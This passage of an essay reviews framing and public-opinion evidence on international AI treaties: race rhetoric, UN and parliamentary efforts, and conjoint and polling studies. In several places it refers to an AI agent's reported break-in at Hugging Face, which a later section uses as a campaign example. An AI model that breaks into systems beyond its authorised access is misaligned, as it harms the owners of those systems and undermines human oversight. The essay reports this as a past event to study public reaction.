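The usual reply is that the competition is real, whatever people call it. The United States restricts China's access to chips, China is trying to replace them, and the gap between the two countries' best models is fairly short. Some Chinese executives have large ambitions too. Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that his company was working towards artificial superintelligence. Public behaviour is also weak evidence of what a government intends, since a state trying to win quietly would look much like one that was not trying.

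Both sides can be partly right, because countries can compete over different things. Turobov thinks it would be naive to dismiss the competition, but points out that Washington tends to measure leadership by computing power, market value and test scores, while Beijing puts more weight on how widely its economy and public services use AI. A contest to sell AI to hospitals puts much less pressure on safety than a contest to build superintelligence first.

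The critics' argument is awkward for supporters of a treaty. If the dangerous race is mainly between American companies, Congress could slow it without a treaty, and an agreement with China would be mostly a precaution.

Turobov's main complaint is that people who see AI as a race between the United States and China overlook everyone else. The project Turobov leads analysed 1,041 policy documents from bodies including the UN, NATO, the African Union and ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. It found that these bodies were converging on similar priorities, such as accountability for algorithmic decisions, data protection and help for workers. Their methods differ. ASEAN wants citizens to know when AI affects a decision about them, while APEC, a group of Pacific economies, relies on officials who must authorise the system. This is useful evidence that governments can cooperate without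 identical laws. But none of the shared priorities Turobov lists would limit what a frontier developer may train, and the United States and China would find it hardest to agree on such limits.

### The vocabulary of autumn 2026

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, also used the race metaphor, but to warn of a different danger. On 16 September he said that the world could not afford "a race to the bottom on AI safety", according to AsiaOne. In his account everyone loses such a race, so the leading countries should talk to each other, exchange information and agree on guardrails.

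On 24 November the UN chief compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, industries that he said had earned trust "because we acted to hold their makers to account". Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he wanted common ways to evaluate and verify risks, and a multilateral framework with independent oversight. The comparison makes inspection sound like a routine measure, which a government can accept without believing that extinction is near. It also makes the task sound easier than it is, because aircraft inspectors have decades of crashes to learn from and know fairly well what a safe wing looks like, while AI evaluators have nothing comparable.

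Pope Leo XIV also emphasised institutions. Catholic World News reported that he told AI scientists on 30 October that people already know many of the right ethical principles and now need institutions, especially international ones, to apply them. He thus attributes the problem more to missing institutions than to any wrongdoer, which makes it easier for companies and rival states to listen, but also easier for each to assume that somebody else should act.

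The Paris Declaration of 9 November calls the opportunities and risks of frontier models "inherently global" because the models' development, deployment and impact cross borders. The text published by the Government of the Netherlands adds that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Nine AI companies signed the declaration, which may explain why it blames nobody. Governments that agree a risk is global may still disagree about whether it calls for a treaty, since national laws can also prevent harm abroad.

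Trump went further by renaming AI "super intelligence". His term covers even chatbots and programs that read X-rays, whereas campaigners use the word for something far more capable that nobody has built. A voter who hears that campaigners want to ban superintelligence could now reasonably think they want to ban all AI. The new name also sounds like praise, so a regulator who proposes to restrict "super intelligence" may seem to be against intelligence.

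Entman cites the sociologist William Gamson's observation that once a term is widely accepted, anyone who uses another risks losing credibility or not being understood. Trump's term is not yet that widely accepted, since official Chinese accounts still mostly use "AI", as does the Paris Declaration. The practical risk is confusion between negotiators, which a treaty could avoid by defining the systems it covers through measurements such as training compute.

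Some supporters of AI safety work worry about their own side's language. On 21 September, at an event during the UN General Assembly, a reporter asked members of the UN's scientific panel about recent warnings of extinction. Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic that month, had said that AI developers believed their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Joelle Barral replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful" and that scientists should work out what they know and what they don't, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, complained that people talked about AI risk as either the end of everything or unimportant.

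Barral is an executive at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in calmer coverage. That does not explain Ressa's position, since a year earlier she had used a speech at the UN to launch the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. She evidently thinks people can argue for strict limits less dramatically. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, took a middle position. He distinguished what scientists know from what they can "plausibly extrapolate", and wanted a worldwide discussion of both the uncertainty and how severe the risks might be.

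If people are still alive in 2030, sceptics will cite Coxon's remark against more careful forecasts, as Trump already does with an exaggerated version of a climate report. Any warning that names a date carries this risk, but a scientist who expects a disaster within a few years can hardly leave that out to sound moderate.

### From a signature to a vote

By December 2025 campaigners at ControlAI, the group that Andrea Miotti runs, had persuaded more than 100 members of the British Parliament from several parties to back a public statement. They included Des Browne, a former Labour defence secretary, and two former Conservative ministers, Zac Goldsmith and Jonathan Berry (who had been responsible for AI). The statement presents superintelligence as a danger to both national and global security, two frames that securitisation theorists often treat as opposed. Its signatories ask the government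 to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems, but the statement does not mention a treaty.

A hundred supporters are about 7% of the roughly 1,450 members of the two houses. Even if they had all been in the House of Commons, they would have been far short of the 326 needed for a majority. Browne, Goldsmith and Berry all sit in the House of Lords, which can delay most laws but not usually stop them. The list also includes only members who said yes, so we can't tell from it how many refused, or how many would vote against their party leaders over AI.

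Legislators can sign a call for "binding rules" without choosing a compute limit, paying for inspectors or explaining to a local employer why its project needs a licence. People who agree on the call may still disagree about all of these. Ministers control most of the time in the House of Commons and negotiate treaties, so other members can press for an AI treaty but cannot start talks on one. In May 2024 the House of Lords passed a bill by Chris Holmes, a Conservative, to create an AI authority, but it got no further before that year's general election.

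In Canada even a government bill failed. The Liberal government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, which would have placed duties on developers of high-impact systems. The bill was still in committee in January 2025 when the session of Parliament ended at Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's request, so it lapsed.

Two members of the European Parliament, the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei and the German Green Sergey Lagodinsky, supported the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Benifei had also helped to lead the Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, which it approved in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. Unlike the Act, the Global Call has no fines and no authority to impose them. By early December 2026, weeks before the Call's deadline, governments had not agreed on any red lines.

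The US Senate provides a rare case of two of the frames competing in a recorded vote. Cruz supported the 2025 measure to stop states from regulating AI, partly to stay ahead of China. Blackburn opposed it because of the harm to children and artists. On 1 July the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1, with Cruz voting in the majority. Blackburn's argument may have helped, but many state governments were also defending their own powers, so the vote does not show that one frame beat the other. The vote left states free to regulate AI but created no new protection, and that December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

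## Does calling the risk global win public support?

A survey experiment can isolate the effect of one argument or one feature of a proposal, because researchers choose at random what each person sees. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) used one in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* to compare international AI rules with national ones. In December 2025, the survey company Dynata put their questions to 14,239 adults in seven countries.

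The study was a conjoint experiment, in which people compare proposals whose features vary at random. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI at work, in policing and in warfare. Every proposal had a purpose (protecting people from AI harms or promoting innovation), an author (governments or technology firms) and a level (national or international). Respondents chose one proposal from each pair and rated both on a seven-point scale.

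Respondents chose safety proposals about 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. The gap between international and national rules was about 3 points, as was the gap between governments and firms.

Every pair has one winner, so the shares for international and national proposals average 50%. A 3-point gap therefore means that people chose about 51.5% of the international proposals they saw and 48.5% of the national ones. Pairs with two international or two national proposals dilute this result. There were eight possible proposals and no identical pairs, so each proposal had seven possible opponents, four of them at the other level. If p is the chance that an international proposal beats a national one:

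51.5% = (3/7) × 50% + (4/7) × p

This makes p about 53%. The same calculation for safety against innovation gives just over 60%. The proposal shown first on the screen won 56% of the time. Random assignment keeps this order effect from biasing the result, but the preference for international rules is mild enough to be smaller than it. Even the less popular features had average ratings above the midpoint, so many people who preferred international rules would probably have accepted national ones.

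The average also hides a division between countries:

| Country | Average agreement that AI requires regulation (1 to 7) | Preferred level |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 5.28 | International |
| China | 5.59 | National |
| Germany | 5.30 | International |
| India | 4.77 | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | International |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | International |
| United States | 5.40 | No clear preference |

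The public did not prefer international rules in the two countries whose consent matters most for a frontier AI treaty. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people's views reflect their country's competitive position. The Chinese government supports a central role for the UN, so Chinese respondents were not simply repeating its view.

Support for international rules was strongest for warfare, though Chinese respondents strongly preferred national rules there too. People who thought their country should work with others on global problems, even if that meant giving up some sovereignty, preferred international rules, while those who disagreed had almost no preference. Left-right ideology made little difference.

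In this survey, people who saw AI as a risk preferred safety over innovation much more strongly than others did, but their views on national and international rules differed much less from everyone else's.

The experiment did not cover frontier development, limits on training compute or superintelligence. Respondents all read the same balanced introduction to each subject, so the experiment did not test different descriptions of the risk. A proposal for the "international level" could mean anything from shared standards to foreign inspectors, and respondents did not know what it would cost or whether rival countries would comply.

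### What people want from an agreement

Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, present early results from a conjoint experiment on those missing details. Between June and August 2024, 45,135 people in China, Germany, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States compared proposals for a global AI agreement. The proposals varied in four ways:

- The number of countries taking part ranged from 40 to 160, out of 195.
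- The UN, the EU, the United States, China, or India and Brazil together led the drafting.
- Enforcement was global, multilateral, domestic or absent.
- The subject was user data, job losses, discrimination, misinformation, autonomous weapons or AI risk in general.

People in the experiment most strongly preferred wide participation, and they also favored UN leadership and some means of enforcement. An arrangement like the Montreal Protocol fits these preferences better than the draft by Scher and colleagues, which would leave decisions to the United States and China. But the experiment did not include joint American and Chinese leadership as an option, so it cannot show how people would react to that.

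Every proposal in this experiment was international, so respondents who preferred national rules still had to choose an international one. This may explain why Chinese respondents preferred national rules in one survey and UN leadership in another.

People most often named autonomous weapons and job losses as concerns, but they gave the most support to proposals for an agreement on user data. Gallego and colleagues wonder whether people think global rules would work better for privacy. If so, a campaigner who makes people more afraid of a danger may also have to convince them that an agreement could reduce it.

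Earlier research on climate agreements included cost, which both AI experiments left out. In 2013 the political scientists Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve published a conjoint experiment conducted in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Support was higher for agreements that cost households less, shared the costs fairly, included more countries and imposed a small sanction on countries that missed their targets. These features affected support in much the same way in all four countries.

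The AI results on participation and enforcement fit this pattern. People, like players in the assurance game, seem more willing to accept limits when others must accept them too. The finding on cost should worry campaigners, because nobody in the AI experiments had to accept a delayed medicine, a more expensive service or a smaller pension fund in return for an agreement, and support would probably fall if they did. The climate result on sanctions gives no reason to think that people would welcome severe ones, such as air strikes on data centres.

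People sometimes support a global policy even when it would cost them money. Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch (2025), in *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies*, surveyed 40,680 people in 20 countries about a worldwide carbon price that would pay everyone an equal cash sum. Strong majorities backed it, including three-quarters of Europeans in the countries they studied most closely. About half of Americans also backed it, although it would leave the typical American worse off. No government has adopted the scheme.

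One reason may be that people can support a policy without giving it much thought. For *Public Acceptance of International Redistribution in High-Income Countries*, Fabre (2025) surveyed 12,000 people in eleven countries and found that they saw global inequality as a serious injustice but not a prominent concern. Politicians can safely ignore such an opinion. AI may have had the same problem, at least in 2025. In a June survey of about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries, respondents ranked it below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

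### Messages about an arms race

The nearest thing to a direct test of a global message against a national one is an American experiment from 2018. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes it as part of a wider survey of 2,000 adults, which the Centre for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford University, published in 2019. All the participants first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing more, and the others each read one of three short news articles:

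| Article | Main argument | Person quoted |
|---|---|---|
| Nationalist | The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China | A senior National Security Council official |
| Risks of a race | The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war | Elon Musk |
| Common humanity | The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and AI should serve all people | Stephen Hawking |

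The researchers then asked about two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if the United States had to give up some advantages.

Only Musk's warning clearly changed opinion, reducing agreement with military investment by 27% on GovAI's figures. None of the articles clearly increased support for cooperation, and the appeal to common humanity had no clear effect on views of either cooperation or military investment.

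This is weak evidence against global framing, because the articles differed in more than their frame. Some readers may have trusted Musk more than Hawking, or found his warning more vivid. Everyone had also just read about an arms race, which could have weakened the effect of a gentler message. And the questions were about military AI and were asked more than four years before the release of ChatGPT.

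In the survey, support for military investment was almost uncorrelated with support for cooperation (the correlation was −0.05). Many Americans evidently saw no contradiction in racing China and cooperating with it. Respondents who read Musk's warning were more likely to treat the two policies as alternatives. GovAI concluded that communicators need to explain the trade-off, so it isn't enough to say that everyone is in danger.

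### Extinction, jobs and children

A later American test compared kinds of danger. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 people which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. There were 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, and each question offered four random messages from which to pick the most and the least compelling. In its simplest form, a message's score in this kind of test is:

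(times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times it appeared

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, which also had the most consistent scores. Weapons of mass destruction came next, with modest results that were strongest among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Inequality and mental health did worse. Extinction came last overall, and its best result was fourth out of six, among people aged 18 to 24.

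Trippenbach and colleagues think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers they have never experienced. A parent can easily imagine a child becoming attached to a chatbot but has no similar reference point for losing control of a superintelligence.

The scores are relative, so they cannot show that extinction messages have no effect. One theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had persuaded people. The test also measured willingness to act on AI in general and did not ask about a treaty. Its designers came from the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations and the Seismic Foundation, which tries to build public pressure for AI safety. They ran the test in October 2025, before any AI agent had caused a widely reported break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

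Their advice is to campaign on everyday harms, so that AI becomes important enough to voters for governments to act on the larger risks too. The last step is weak because national laws can deal with most everyday harms. The focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe give another reason for doubt. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own job with political action, because they often thought it was up to them to retrain.

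A campaign could also combine everyday harms with extreme ones. Critics think extinction warnings distract people from problems that AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Participants saw five headlines about existential risk, five about present harms, five about benefits, or, in the control group, none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the writing quality similar across groups.

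The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance once the researchers allowed for the number of tests they had run. In the larger third experiment, readers rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance.

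There is little sign that campaigners must choose between warning about extinction and warning about bias or lost jobs. The effect of the headlines was small, though, and people still thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones. Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions soon after people saw a single set of headlines, and years of news coverage may have a different effect.

### When a warning becomes an event

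The break-in at Hugging Face gave campaigners an example they had not had before. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, in late July and in August, with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial while hearing a message to show how they feel about it.

The July script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as evidence of catastrophic risk. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August script, the researchers replaced the warnings with a simple account of the break-in. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. The danger had seemed like fearmongering in July, but now it seemed plausible, including to conservatives.

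The script's proposals were government tests, incident reports, a way to shut AI down in a crisis, tighter controls on chip exports, freedom for states to pass their own laws, and more local control over data centres. It contained no mention of a treaty. Participants in the first round supported such policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy.

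Some conservative men worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same. Unexpectedly, most of these men supported a binding international agreement. They did so out of concern about a rival, without first accepting that humanity shares a common interest. If this reasoning is widespread, campaigners might persuade more conservatives by explaining how a treaty would bind China than by calling AI a global problem.

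The evidence for that is thin. Engagious does not report the number of participants or name a sponsor, and focus groups cannot measure how common an opinion is. The researchers also changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the new example may not explain the whole difference. Still, the idea is promising enough to test in a proper experiment.

### What polls measure

Poll results on AI depend heavily on the choices people are offered. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, an American research group, ran its own poll of 1,007 likely voters. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), found that support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions. Wording explains only part of this range, because the questions also described different policies. Support was lowest for national security tests of the most capable models and highest for mandatory safety standards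 when the alternative was no regulation.

The results for a ban on AI more powerful than today's, lasting until research proves it safe, show the effect of the alternatives more clearly:

| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban | 66% to 21% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% |

A campaigner could truthfully report that 63% of voters chose a ban, and an opponent that 21% did. Support for banning a local data centre also depended on the alternative offered. 57% of voters chose the ban when the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules, but only 38% chose an identically worded ban when the alternative came with safeguards.

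Other polls on prohibition need the same caution. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported in September that about two-thirds of voters supported a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar for an AI pause and a ban on superintelligence. A month later, Mousicos' *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) reported that over half of respondents opposed companies building superintelligent systems. Neither result shows that people would prefer a ban to strict licensing. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarises its September poll as showing that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

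Few polls cover international rules. The closest question in the June survey was about coordinating with allies on standards, which 55% of voters supported and 26% opposed. Support was 55% among Democrats and 49% among Republicans, each party's lowest figure among the 15 measures that the AI Policy Institute compared by party. By comparison, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans supported a guaranteed off switch, and 61% and 72% supported export controls. Because the question was about allies, the 55% is not evidence of support for a treaty with China.

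The most direct result on a treaty comes from the University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which reports that a bipartisan majority of Americans favoured an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Respondents had also found the argument that regulation harms innovation at least somewhat persuasive, so their support was not just a reaction to a one-sided question. But autonomous weapons are a familiar danger with obvious victims, and a ban on them would not affect products such as ChatGPT.

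International bodies get more support when a survey asks people to choose who should be in charge. For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 400 registered voters who "should manage risks from advanced AI". The Transformative Futures Institute, an American non-profit research group, paid for the survey. More than half of the voters chose an answer that combined international treaties, intergovernmental organisations and NGOs, while about 26% chose technology companies. The result is hard to interpret because someone who trusts NGOs more than governments might choose the combined answer without wanting a treaty.

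The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, asked Americans who should decide how it develops. International scientific organisations were among the most popular choices, along with national regulators and independent scientific bodies, and AI companies came fourth. Just under two-thirds of adults also supported an immediate pause until developers had proved AI safe. The answers on who should decide may reflect trust in scientists as much as trust in international authority. They suggest the public would support a body like the IPCC, but might not support an inspectorate with power over American data centres.

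### Fear of AI and fear of a rival

The think tank RAND used its own survey panel to ask 2,000 American adults a similar question in March and April 2025. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that 78% rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI at six or more out of ten. The share was 72% both for the importance of American leadership in AI and for concern about Chinese leadership.

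Respondents then said whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above", but more than half of those who chose another answer picked either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business. Many Americans who want their country to lead are therefore open to sharing control, though a large number have no settled view. Because the question was about who should run advanced AI, the answers are better evidence of support for a joint laboratory than for a treaty that limits private companies.

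Sargent and colleagues also estimated how each attitude relates to that choice when the others stay the same. For example, each extra point of support for monitoring multiplies the odds of choosing a multinational partnership, compared with "none of the above", by about 1.23. This multiplier is the number e raised to the power of the model's coefficient, 0.208.

| One more point out of ten on | Odds of choosing a multinational partnership | Odds of choosing the US government |
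|---|---|---|
| Importance of monitoring AI | × 1.23 | × 1.12 |
| Importance of American leadership | × 1.18 | × 1.26 |
| Concern about Chinese leadership | × 0.96 (no clear effect) | × 1.14 |

People who wanted more monitoring were drawn most to a multinational partnership, while those who worried about China leaned towards American control. This fits the idea that people's fears affect the remedy they want, but it shows only that the attitudes go together. Someone who already likes international cooperation may favour both monitoring and a partnership for that reason, and persuading a sceptic that AI needs monitoring might not change their view of the UN.

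The wish to lead is common but not overwhelming. Pew, a research organisation that The Pew Charitable Trusts fund, surveyed 3,488 American adults in June 2026. It asked how important it is for the United States to be "the world's leader in developing artificial intelligence". Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) gives these results:

| Group | Extremely or very important | Somewhat important | Not too or not at all important |
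|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 43% | 34% | 22% |
| Republicans and those who lean Republican | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| Democrats and those who lean Democratic | 34% | 35% | 29% |

Only 12% thought the United States was ahead of China, while 36% thought China was ahead and a third were not sure. People who wrongly believe their country is behind may be less willing to accept a freeze, because they would expect it to preserve China's advantage.

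Older Americans are the age group most worried about AI and also the keenest for the United States to lead in it. Pew Research Center found that 56% of Americans aged 65 or over considered US leadership in AI extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30. In the AI Policy Institute's survey that month, 73% of voters aged 65 or over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35.

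Fear of AI does not always make people less willing to see it used, even for military purposes. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI that differed in how lethal they were and how much control people kept. The hypothesis was that respondents who saw greater risks in AI would be less supportive of these uses, but they were more supportive. One possible explanation is that people who think AI is dangerous also want their own army to have it.

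### Three separate claims

Three claims each need their own evidence: that people fear AI, that they want international rules, and that calling the risk global will win them over. Campaigners sometimes infer each claim from the one before it.

There is good evidence, at least in the United States, that the public is concerned about AI as a threat to human survival. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found in September 2026 that 73% of Americans were concerned about this potential threat. But it also quotes Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, who said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. Someone with that worry may want better policing more than limits on training. In the same poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, which a national regulator could set without an international agreement.

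The public does support international rules, but less strongly, and support varies with the country, the subject and the question asked. A European government proposing such rules could expect more public support than an American one, and a treaty on AI weapons would probably be more popular than a limit on training compute. The surveys give much less reason to expect voters to punish a leader who pursued neither.

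The claim about framing is largely untested. None of these studies described the same frontier AI risk as global to one random group and as national to another, then asked both about the same treaty. A fair test would keep the facts, speaker and message length the same, and change only whether the victims were "people everywhere" or "our country". A third group would read no message, so that researchers could detect an effect even if both versions worked equally well. The treaty would need a stated cost and a clear rule about China. Researchers would also have to run the test in China, because a message that persuades Americans is of limited use if it makes Chinese respondents suspicious.

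The test would have to be large. If s is the share of people who support the treaty and d is the difference the message makes, researchers who want an 80% chance of detecting that difference need roughly this many people in each group:

16 × s × (1 − s) ÷ d²

When support is at 55%, detecting a 10-point effect takes about 400 people per group, and detecting a 3-point effect takes about 4,400. Pilots with about 40 participants, like those posted on internet forums, are too small to settle the question. With 20 people reading each message, the difference between the groups has a margin of error of about 31 points.
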